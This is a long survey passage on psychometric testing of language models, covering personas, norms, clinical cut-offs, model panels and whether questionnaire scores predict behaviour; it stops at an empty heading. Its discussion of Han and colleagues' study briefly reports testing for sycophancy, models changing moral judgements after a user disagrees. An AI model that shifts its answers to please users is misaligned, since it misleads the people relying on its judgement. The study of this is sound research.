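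If both questionnaires measure extraversion, the two extraversion scores should correlate strongly, and much more strongly than extraversion on one does with agreeableness on the other. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted an average correlation of at least .60 for the same trait and a gap of at least .40 to the correlations with other traits. The last column here is the difference between the two figures before it:

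| | Same trait | Gap to other traits | Implied correlation with other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | .56 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 | .44 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | .00 | −.02 | .02 |

Base models failed completely. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones usually did better, and Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met both standards. Scores also correlated with the other scales much as they do in people. Across Flan-PaLM 540B's respondents, for example, conscientiousness had a correlation of .74 with the value placed on achievement. These substantial results show that the failure Sühr and colleagues found with three models in 2023 does not extend to every model, test and prompt.

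But these results are weaker than they look. The 1,250 respondents share 50 biographies, so there are far fewer independent characters than respondents. Even in the two best models, different traits correlated at about .4, above the .1 to .3 usual in people.

Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because of the repeated biographies, and relied on these correlations instead. They did run an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the 300 items loaded at least .30 on the expected factor. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did. For four models, they also checked whether the usual trait scores matched the factors, and reported strong average correlations, from .62 to .73. But GPT-4o's extraversion scores correlated at only .41 with its extraversion factor, so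 the two shared about 17% of their variance. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the correlation was .19. Averaging the extraversion items would therefore give a poor measure of the extraversion factor in both models.

### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used real people instead of invented characters. In their data, 272 Taiwanese students had filled out seven questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the student's answers to the other six. They repeated this for every student and every starting questionnaire, using 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

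The researchers then compared the correlations between 16 subscales in the predictions with those among the students. The two patterns were similar for the larger models. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the two sets of correlations correlated at .81, but the predictions exaggerated the relationships. The slope was 1.53, so a difference of .20 between two correlations among students corresponded to a difference of about .31 in the predictions. Small models understated the relationships, with slopes of little more than .5.

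Part of the exaggeration may be a correction. Unreliable questionnaires weaken the correlations between people's scores, and the usual remedy is to divide by the reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}$$

Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of .30 between two scales with alphas of .70 to .43. Hsu and colleagues applied this correction to the students' scores on the seven whole questionnaires and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. With all 16 subscales, however, the corrected slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which no longer showed exaggeration. The slopes were 1.22 to 1.36 when they kept only the five subscales with an alpha of at least .80. They have good reason to distrust the full set, because four of its subscales have just two items and very low alphas, which make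 the correction too large. But the five reliable subscales provide only ten correlations, so it remains unclear whether the models exaggerate the relationships between the underlying traits as well as those between the scores.

There is also reason to expect exaggerated correlations even from a model that has learned exactly how people's traits are related. Suppose that extraversion and loneliness correlate at −.40, and that a forecaster knows only how extraverted each student is. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, the best forecast of loneliness is −.40 times extraversion. These forecasts correlate with extraversion at −1, because they leave out everything else that makes students lonely, such as a recent move or a breakup. Hsu and colleagues used each model's most probable answer, so their data lack most of the variation that such other causes produce. Their result is therefore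 good evidence that the larger models have learned which traits go together, but a data set made of such answers would be a poor imitation of a survey.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one in which simulated philosophers' views correlated too strongly across questions, and another in which neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. It also cites Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's finding that a statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated employees.

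Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. For each subscale, they took a model's average activations when the prompt described someone with the highest possible scores and subtracted the average for someone with the lowest. The difference gave each subscale a direction. In the larger instruction-tuned models, subscales that correlated among the students also had similar directions, with a match of .66 for Qwen 14B Instruct. In base models, the match never exceeded .14. Controlling for similarity in the items' wording changed the match by less than .03 in every model. Overlapping words alone therefore do not explain how the larger models represent the relations between human traits, though the finding still concerns other people's traits rather than the models' own.

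### Why one model can show five factors and a panel only one

The persona studies do not contradict the panel study, because they analyse differences between characters, while the panel study analyses differences between models. The characters a model plays may differ along five factors, even though the models themselves might differ mainly in how carefully they answer questionnaires.

Serapio-García and colleagues showed that a model can change one trait without changing the others much when instructed to. They told models how talkative, energetic and so on to be, varying one trait at a time across nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. In 11 of 12 models, the score on the intended trait followed the instruction closely, with average rank correlations of .80 or more, and the other traits changed much less. In one 62-billion-parameter model, for example, median openness stayed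 near 3 whichever other trait the prompt changed. Every model had less control over the traits when a prompt set all five at once. Without such instructions, even models that can change traits separately may all answer as much the same agreeable, conscientious assistant, in which case the 244 members of Zierahn and colleagues' panel would have roughly the same personality.

The persona results are the relevant ones for a company that wants its chatbot to play a shy librarian or a cheerful salesman. A questionnaire can check whether the model has interpreted the persona instruction correctly, but not whether it will stay in character for the rest of the conversation.

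They also matter for piloting a draft questionnaire. Cipriani and colleagues recommend simulated data for early pilots, and an item that loads on the wrong factor even among simulated respondents probably needs rewriting. But exaggerated correlations can make a weak scale look ready to use. Suppose four items correlate at .25 in people and the simulation inflates this by half, to .375. Alpha would be .71 in the simulated data, which many researchers would accept, but only .57 in people.

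Replacing people in a study of how traits relate to each other is a more demanding use, and the evidence for it is mostly unfavourable. The simulated correlations tend to be too strong, some have the wrong sign, and they change with the choice of characters. A researcher would need human data to find out which correlations to trust, and would then have less need for the simulation.

The persona results don't help describe a model's own character or audit one model against another. Serapio-García and colleagues' high validity figures for GPT-4o come from GPT-4o playing 50 people, so they give no reason to trust its score when it answers as itself. The panel is better evidence for these purposes, and it does not support a profile with five separate scores. If an auditor finds that a new model is more agreeable, more conscientious and more extraverted than the last one, the three results probably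 reflect a single difference.

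## Which norms a model's score can be compared with

The claim that a model is "one standard deviation more agreeable than the average person" depends on three assumptions. The first is scalar invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same trait level would get the same score on average. The second is that the model and the people in the norm sample answered under similar conditions. The third is that those people are a sensible group to compare a model with.

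Differences in conditions alone can change the result completely. When Salecha and colleagues asked GPT-4 20 items at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. They put the change at 1.11 human standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.766 points. If the human mean were 2.87, the z-score with 20 items would be

$$z = \frac{2.02 - 2.87}{0.766} \approx -1.11$$

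and GPT-4 would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 13th. The same model would be exactly average or calmer than 87% of people, depending on the size of the batch. A different human mean would not solve the problem. With a mean of 3.2, GPT-4 would drop from the 33rd percentile to the 6th.

The batch of 20 statements is probably the better match for human norms, because people normally see the whole questionnaire, and anyone who takes a personality test online knows what it is. A researcher who sends a model one bare statement at a time and then compares its score with human norms is arguably comparing results from two different tests.

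### Why a human-looking average proves little

Sühr and colleagues cite human averages from 2.89 to 3.66. These are close to 3, the score a respondent gets on a balanced scale by giving every item the same answer. If the human standard deviation is 0.7, an ordinary value for such scales, this respondent scores within one standard deviation of the human average on all five traits, even though the answers don't depend on what the items say.

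Sühr and colleagues connect this to the psychologist Paul Meehl's argument that a theory earns support only from tests it could easily have failed. Comparing averages is not such a test, because neither a match nor a mismatch counts against the idea that the model has a personality. If the model's average is close to the human one, a researcher can conclude that its personality is human-like, and if it is not, that its personality is different. They also draw a parallel with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network supposedly relied on. The maps looked convincing, but researchers then got similar ones from networks with random weights.

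A score far from the human average is harder to dismiss, because a model cannot get one by giving the same answer to every item on a balanced scale. If a model scores two standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, its answers almost certainly depend on what the items say. But they may reflect how desirable the items sound rather than how the model works.

### Nine models and 603,322 people

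Shao and colleagues calculated a z-score for each of their nine models on each Big Five trait, using the model's average over five English and five Chinese runs and the human mean and standard deviation. OpenPsychometrics (2018) collected the human data in English between 2016 and 2018, through a website where anyone can take the 50-item IPIP test. Shao and colleagues kept the 603,322 of 1,015,341 records that had a valid answer to every item and were the only submission from their internet address. They set no minimum response time, so the norm probably includes some people who clicked through without reading.

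With that many respondents, sampling error in the human means is only about 0.001 points, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. These people read English, came across a personality test online and were curious enough to finish it. The rule about internet addresses stops repeat visitors from being counted twice, but it also removes families and classmates who share a connection.

The models' scores overlapped most with people's on extraversion and had the largest standardised differences on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Human averages for extraversion tend to lie near the midpoint (2.89 in the Mini-IPIP sample), so indifferent answers would also overlap with them, and the overlap doesn't show that models are most human on this trait. The models also left about a quarter of the extraversion items unresolved.

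Shao and colleagues did not rescale the scores, because people and models had answered the same items on the same scale. But the two groups were tested and scored differently. People were excluded if they missed even one item, whereas models were scored on whichever items they answered. The models received each item in a separate request. Half of their runs were in Chinese, which tended to raise extraversion and lower agreeableness, emotional stability and intellect, but the norm is entirely English. Shao and colleagues state that they do not assume measurement invariance. The z-scores therefore show how unusual a model's average answers would be among visitors to that website, not how much of a trait the model has.

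The IPIP calls most ready-made norms misleading and advises researchers to compare respondents within their own sample. It does not vouch for the website's data either, but it prefers the large data set that Shao and colleagues used to an older one with 19,719 cases. In the older set, it is unclear whether one of the five scores measures neuroticism or emotional stability, and a researcher who guessed wrong would report the models lowest in neuroticism as the highest.

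The IPIP suggests comparing an individual's score with those of people of the same sex and in a particular age range. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* follows this approach, with separate tables for ages 14–17, 18–25 and 30 and over, based on 18,591 people. The score of a chatbot that answers in English could be looked up in any of the three tables, but we have no basis for choosing one. *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms* describes norming as placing a person's score relative to "the population to which she or he belongs", and a language model does not belong to any human population.

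Leaving out norms altogether is no better. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian and expressed each score as a percentage of the range. It reports high neuroticism in almost all the models, whereas Shao and colleagues found most of theirs more emotionally stable than people. The models, languages and questionnaires all differ, but some of the disagreement may come from comparing scores with the range rather than with human averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages of 2.89 on one trait and 3.66 on another correspond to 47% and 67% of the range. A model at 57% on both would be above the human average on the first trait and below it on the second. Ranking a model's "most pronounced" traits by these percentages therefore depends partly on how the items are worded.

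### Clinical cut-offs

Unlike a norm, a clinical cut-off marks the score above which enough people have a condition to justify further assessment. Researchers set it by giving the questionnaire to people with and without a diagnosis.

The Autism Spectrum Quotient has 50 statements and gives one point for each answer in the autistic direction. A common threshold for people is 32. These are some of the scores that Khadangi and colleagues report for models playing therapy clients:

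| | One item at a time | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 31 | 13 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 15 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 38 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 21 | 30 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the autistic-direction answer to 38 of the 50 statements while playing a client, for a score of 38. Random answers would average 25 and reach 32 only about 3% of the time, so Gemini's answers have some pattern. The same pattern appeared when Gemini saw the whole questionnaire. Grok 4 Fast Beta's score, however, went from far below the threshold to far above it when only the presentation changed.

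A score of 38 would not be a diagnosis for a person either. The chance that someone who reaches the threshold is autistic depends on how common autism is among the people tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of autistic people and 2% of others reach the threshold of 32. If 1% of a population is autistic, then out of 10,000 people, 80 autistic people and 198 others will reach it, so only 29% of those who do are autistic. In a clinic where half of the people referred are autistic, the figure is 98%. Nobody can do this calculation for Gemini, because nobody has a group of models with and without autism to check the threshold against. Clinicians also diagnose autism partly from a person's early development, and a model has no equivalent.

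Anxiety scores have the same problem. The models averaged 13.1 on the GAD-7 (10 counts as moderate anxiety) with the warm therapist and 0.04 with the neutral interviewer. Khadangi and colleagues also had to reword items that referred to a period of time, changing "over the past week", for example, to "over your recent interactions with users". A cut-off based on how often people have had a symptom does not apply to the reworded question, especially if the model has no record of its recent interactions. In the same study, all three model families scored comparatively low on neuroticism, although several configurations reported moderate or severe anxiety. That combination would be surprising in a person, because anxiety is a central part of neuroticism.

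Khadangi and colleagues say that the human ranges have no diagnostic meaning for the models and use them only as a common descriptive scale. Even this use may go too far, since words like "severe" are hard to read as only descriptions. Cut-offs can also become inaccurate for people. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* argues that the American norms for a 344-item clinical questionnaire should be withdrawn because they are so out of date that they identify psychopathology in nearly everyone.

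The answers can still matter for safety, because a chatbot that tells a distressed user about its own shame and worry may do harm whether or not it feels them. The useful measure of that risk is how often the chatbot says such things to users, and a cut-off of 10 or 32 is irrelevant to that.

### Other things to compare a score with

Ye and colleagues conclude that the right reference population for language models "remains undefined". They observe that researchers report raw scores without context, apply human norms, or compare a few models they happened to test. They doubt that the usual idea of a norm applies, because a prompt can change a model's profile and the population of models keeps changing.

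They are right that no single group can serve as the norm for every purpose. But a researcher with a specific question can often find a suitable comparison:

| Compared with | Question it can answer | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | Would these answers be unusual for a person? | a representative sample and the same form of test; scalar invariance for any claim about traits | the model belongs to no human population |
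| A national or language group | Do the answers resemble those of people who speak this language? | a checked translation and local norms | nothing ties a model to one group |
| A panel of models | Does this model answer differently from others? | identical administration and many unrelated models | models are related, and the panel soon goes out of date |
| An earlier version or the base model | What did an update or further training change? | access to both versions under the same conditions | the change may be in answering style |
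| The same model with other prompts | How much does the setting affect the score? | prompts that differ in one respect | no information about whether the score is high |
| Random or constant answers | Could a respondent get this score without reading the items? | the scoring key and answer options | beating it is easy |

A language group is the most natural human match, because the researcher chooses the language. In the study by Xie and colleagues, extraversion scores were 8.2% higher in Russian than in English. On a five-point scale, that would be about 0.4 points, more than half a typical human standard deviation. Comparing a Russian score with English norms would make this shift look like a difference in personality. Russian norms would avoid this, but a close match with them would mainly show that the model imitates Russian speakers' answers well.

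### A norm made of models

A norm based on models avoids the comparison with people. Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, made one for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory from the answers of 41 models. They considered the human norms unsuitable because the average scores of people and models differed too much. They converted each raw score *x* to a T-score, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the norm group:

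$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Vasiliuk and colleagues kept the usual labels for T-scores, so 45 to 55 counts as average and anything above 70 as high. Decades of research connect these labels to behaviour and treatment in people. When the scores come from a panel of models, a T-score of 70 only means two standard deviations above the panel's mean.

It is also unclear whom this mean represents. Each model played 100 characters, first as described and then with each of 45 psychological slants added in turn, such as hopelessness or obsessiveness. In the full design, 4,500 of each model's 4,600 profiles had a slant. A T-score of 50 on depression is the average for these invented characters and does not show how models answer when they are not playing anyone.

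Another problem is that models are related to one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Two Llama models agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

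A standard formula shows how much information this costs. If *n* models have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages, and their answers correlated at about .52. They were therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × .52) ≈ 1.6 independent models. If personality scores behaved the same way, a panel of 25 models made up of five unrelated families of five would be worth about eight. One developer can make a noticeable difference to a panel of that size. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, four of the 25 models came from OpenAI. When the analysis left them out, the similarity of one of the five factors to its original version fell to .611, where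 .95 or more would count as equivalent.

Models from different developers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .74 to .82. If models share such habits when they answer questionnaires, a norm for models should include them, because they are part of what models are like. But if models' scores are similar, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes small differences look large. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points among models and 0.7 among people, a score 0.15 points above the mean is at the 84th percentile for models but the 58th for people. A report that a model is "highly agreeable for a model" should therefore also give the difference in points.

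The small spread of models' scores can also mislead researchers who use models to plan a study with people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that it leads them to greatly underestimate the sample they need. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance, so if the standard deviation among models is a third of that among people, a calculation based on models gives only a ninth of the participants needed.

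Model norms also go out of date quickly. Shao and colleagues tested their panel in April 2026, when its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.4. By November, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* included GPT-6-Luna, which reported no symptoms on the clinical scales. As models like this join a panel, an older model's score can go from average to anxious by comparison, even if its answers stay the same. Anyone who publishes a percentile among models should therefore list the models and give the date.

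### Earlier versions and other prompts

An earlier version is often the most useful comparison for a developer or an auditor. In the linear model of how answers arise, the expected change in an item between the old and the new version is

$$(\alpha_{\text{new}} - \alpha_{\text{old}}) + \lambda\,(\xi_{\text{new}} - \xi_{\text{old}})$$

if the loading λ stays the same. Any bias that both versions share is in both intercepts α and cancels out. No human norm is necessary. But if the update changed the intercept, for example by making the model more willing to choose the ends of the scale, the score will move even though the trait level ξ has not.

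The researcher also has to choose the right predecessor. On a questionnaire with 16 traits, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly identical profiles, while GPT-6-Luna stood out with an emotional stability score of 91 out of 100. On another questionnaire in the same study, GPT-5.6-Luna was already one of the two models with the lowest neuroticism, so some of the apparent change between generations may be a difference between product lines.

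Timing can also confuse the comparison. Shao and colleagues ran their main prompt in April 2026 and an alternative wording in late June. They note that the difference in results may include the effects of any changes the companies made to the models in between. To separate the effect of an update from that of the wording, a researcher has to run both prompts on both versions of a model.

Comparing a chat model with its base model could show the effect of assistant training. But a base model's answers often hardly depend on the items, so a chat model's higher agreeableness score may show only that its answers do depend on them.

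Comparing a model with itself under other prompts shows how far its score can move. Vasiliuk and colleagues compared each character's score with and without a slant. In large chat models, a strong slant moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. They count this as evidence that the scales are valid for models. The result shows that the models can match their answers to a description, but not what the scales measure when there is no description.

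The therapist's manner changed the average GAD-7 score by 13 points out of a possible 21. So if two models, each tested with only one prompt, differ by four points, it would be rash to attribute the difference to the models.

### Answers that ignore the questions

Before comparing a model with people, a researcher can check what a program would score if it ignored the items. A program that picks among the five options at random, with equal probability, averages 3, whichever way the items are keyed. Its average score on a scale with *k* items has a standard deviation of √(2/*k*), which is 0.71 for the four extraversion items of the Mini-IPIP. The 256 people in the norm sample had a mean of 2.89 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so random scores would have almost the same average and spread as theirs. With 60 items per trait, the standard deviation of random scores falls to 0.18, a spread narrow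 enough to distinguish them clearly from people's scores.

An average person also scores at the random level, so the researcher still has to compare the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

Random answers are also a useful baseline when models imitate particular people. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reached 67% accuracy on the Autism Spectrum Quotient, but random answers reached 50%. On the items about attention to detail, GPT-4o got 51% and random answers got 54%.

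Some claims need a baseline of mismatched pairs instead. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, 15 people filled in the questionnaires and then gave them to the chatbots they regularly used. The correlation between each person's profile and their chatbot's across 40 scales ranged from .44 to .88, which the paper treats as a sign that models partly align with their users. But most people and most chatbots score low on scales for severe symptoms and higher on scales for ordinary traits, so almost any two profiles will correlate. The correlations would be evidence of adaptation only if people resembled their own chatbots more than other people's chatbots.

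### Whose opinions a model shares

Opinion surveys have no trait score to look up in a table, so researchers compare a model's whole distribution of answers with a population's. The best-known early study is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the probabilities of the answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with *N* ordered options, they measured similarity as

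$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' views differed from those of the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some of the models trained with human feedback leaned to the left, and the models represented people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

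A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Take a group in which 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

| Compared with this group | Distribution of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A program that picks at random | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | .90 |
| A second group of people | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | .85 |
| A program that always picks the middle | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | .80 |

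The random program has no opinions, but it resembles the first group more than the second group does. The near-equal probabilities in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' census study show that this can happen in practice.

By contrast, the answers of current chat models tend to vary too little. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares frontier models with respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, and finds that each model's values cluster tightly around one point. Most of the models came closest to the rarest of five human value profiles, one that combines stimulation, power and self-direction and describes 10.5% of respondents.

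The closest profile can still be far from a model's answers, so this result does not show that "AI shares the values of one person in ten". The average distance between people in the study was 0.527. The closed models' average distance from the human mean was 87% greater than this, and the open models' was 43% greater. If 0.527 is the distance between two randomly chosen people, the comparison understates how unusual the models are, because a typical person is closer to the mean than to another person by a factor of about √2. People would then be about 0.37 from the mean, and the closed models about 0.98.

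It is also unclear what a model's distribution of answers represents. In a population, 60% agreement with a statement is the share of people who hold that view, but a model that agrees in 60% of runs may be undecided, sensitive to chance, or imitating a divided public. Only the last is a success for a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. Someone who wants to know which views a chatbot will pass on to its users may learn less from a 60/40 split that matches the public than from what the chatbot says when a user asks for advice.

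*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) points out that even a model that closely matches a population's averages may do so for the wrong reasons and then fail to predict individuals. Opinions also change after a model's training data end. A model may match an old survey because it has learned something general about the population, or because the published results were in its training data. Researchers can test this with a survey published after the training data ended. If the model matches that survey much less closely, the earlier match was a poor guide to what the population thinks now.

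## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

A norm shows how unusual a score is, but people who use personality tests usually want to know what the respondent will do. An employer who gives applicants a conscientiousness test hopes high scorers will miss fewer deadlines. Missed deadlines are then the criterion, and their correlation with test scores is the test's criterion validity.

One criterion is rarely enough to validate a test. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by its nomological network, the relationships that theory predicts for the trait. Extraversion scores should correlate strongly with other extraversion tests, moderately with sensation seeking and hours spent socialising, and hardly at all with spelling. A model's scores would need to show a similar network to count as a measure of extraversion.

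### How well questionnaires predict behaviour in people

Questionnaires predict people's behaviour only modestly, so the human benchmark for models is low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions reach about .47. At a correlation of .20, the person with the higher trait score in a random pair will show more of the behaviour about 56% of the time. At .47, the person with the stronger intention will do so about 66% of the time. More specialised reviews find similar correlations for intentions, with .41 for exercise in *Inconsistency between words and deeds* and .45 for food in *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*.

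Traits do so poorly partly because a single act is a poor sample of what someone is like. *How Stable, Really?* describes research by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people varied more from one moment to the next than they differed from each other. Averaging over many occasions helps. If one act correlates with the trait at *r*, and acts on different occasions correlate with each other at ρ, the average of *n* acts correlates with the trait at

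$$r_n = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

If a trait correlates with a single act at *r* = .20, and acts correlate with each other at ρ = .15, the average of 20 acts would correlate with the trait at .46. This fits the human data. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* cites correlations from .18 to .56 between traits and averages of repeated observations.

Even a good correlation between what people say and what they do does not mean that changing the first will change the second. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a vaccination study from Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

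### Broad traits and single tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, show the same links between traits and behaviour as people do. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation. In separate conversations, they did tasks adapted from psychology. They decided how many of 32 cards to turn over in a gambling game, paired the names of social groups with good or bad words, and stated how confident they were in their answers to factual questions. To test for sycophancy, the researchers also had them answer moral dilemmas twice, the second time after reading that a user disagreed.

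About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

About half of the significant correlations had the wrong sign, and this counts against the questionnaires more than the 24% does. With 27 runs of one model, a true correlation of .20 would reach significance only about one time in six, but nearly all of the significant results would have the right sign.

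The study's design may explain this just as well as a lack of character in the models would. When Han and colleagues looked at each model separately, the variation came from repeated runs with three system prompts and three temperatures, and their analysis controlled for both. The remaining variation was mostly chance, which does not carry over from one conversation to another.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the models' self-descriptions. Personas written to be agreeable sharply raised self-reported agreeableness, but their effect on sycophancy was weak and depended on how the researchers wrote the persona. Personas with strong self-regulation changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. This is better evidence of a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. However, the experiment tested only two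 traits, each on one task, and some studies that Zierahn and colleagues cite did find that personality prompts affected behaviour.

### Whether the chosen behaviour is a fair test

Card games are far from what most people use chatbots for. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, chose tasks closer to ordinary use and compared 17 models with each other, so the variation came from differences between models. These were the pairs:

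| Questionnaire | Task | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | 48 reference letters, half for "Kelly" and half for "Joseph" | stereotyped differences in wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users | how much better off the areas suggested to white users were |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | advice on 227 dilemmas | how often the advice favoured care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

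Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts. Sexism correlated with racism at .47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at .43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −.37. But with 17 models, none of these correlations is significant by the usual two-sided test.

Questionnaire scores were weakly or negatively linked to behaviour. Models with low racism scores tended to steer Black users towards worse-off neighbourhoods more than models with high scores did. Jung and colleagues conclude that the tests do not reflect what models do. They suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

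That is plausible, but the tasks also have problems. On the housing task, larger models within a family tended to show more bias. The gap was almost exactly zero for Gemma 3 1B and 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. A very small model may lack information about which neighbourhoods are better off, which would leave it unable to discriminate. The correlation between racism scores and housing advice may then partly reflect model size.

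The sexism measure has a stranger flaw. It counts words from five lists, and the published list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be stereotypically female, contains "her" and "him" but not "his". Take two 300-word letters that are identical except for the name and the pronouns, each with 10 other communal words. Kelly's letter uses "her" 12 times, where Joseph's has "his" 9 times and "him" 3 times. Kelly's letter then has 22 communal words and Joseph's 13, for an odds ratio of

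$$\frac{22/278}{13/287} \approx 1.75$$

Averaging this ratio with those of the other four lists, which are all 1, gives a sexism score of 1.15 for two letters that contain no stereotypes. The real models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so the measure may have partly picked up how often they use pronouns, which a sexism questionnaire shouldn't be expected to predict.

The sample is also too small to rule out a link as strong as the one seen in people. Jung and colleagues had to leave one model out of the behavioural comparison, and with the remaining 16, an observed correlation of .20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.33 to .63. The practical warning still holds despite these objections, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism yet filled women's references with phrases about warmth and generosity.

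### Replies to everyday questions

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used replies that other researchers had already linked to traits in people. The replies come from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real questions to chatbots, online forums and an advice column, each with five possible replies. 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable, for example, if people who rated it as more like their own thinking tended to score higher on agreeableness (a correlation of at least .30).

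The researchers did not let the models write freely. For each of eight open models, they calculated the probability of every reply and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait or value. This gave a ranking, such as openness first and neuroticism last, which they compared with the model's ranking on questionnaires. These are the average rank correlations:

| | Ten values | Big Five |
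|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either did with the replies. The Big Five correlations are very rough because each involves only five ranks, and they ranged from −.80 to .90 across models.

The scoring also makes the replies a noisy standard for judging the questionnaire. A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, but the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained when Song, Choi and colleagues used the probability per token instead. Different traits also appear in different questions, and some questions have more predictable answers than others, so a trait could rank low because its replies belong to unusual situations. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same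 question would have removed this problem.

In people, the two kinds of measure are related. Participants identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, even when the researchers had estimated the links between replies and traits from other participants. People also gave somewhat similar ratings to replies expressing the same value, which accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The models' probabilities showed no more of this similarity than chance would produce. Because the similarity is weak in people too, its absence in models is less striking than it sounds.

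Song, Choi and colleagues think that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item is about. The models could usually match a questionnaire item to its trait but could hardly ever do the same for a reply. The researchers then rewrote the Big Five items to be less obvious, turning "is talkative" into a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the rewritten items, the traits explained 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%. The corresponding fall for values, from 53% to 43%, was not statistically significant.

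Questionnaire scores and reply probabilities also differed when models were given personas. The researchers told seven of the models to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between people in the European Social Survey. On the longer values questionnaire, the changes resembled the human differences, with an average similarity of .60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the reply probabilities, the average was −.03. The changes in questionnaire scores were also about three times as large as the human differences. A model can therefore give a recognizable but exaggerated version of an older conservative's values on a questionnaire without becoming more likely to give the advice such a person would give.

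### Asking about the behaviour itself

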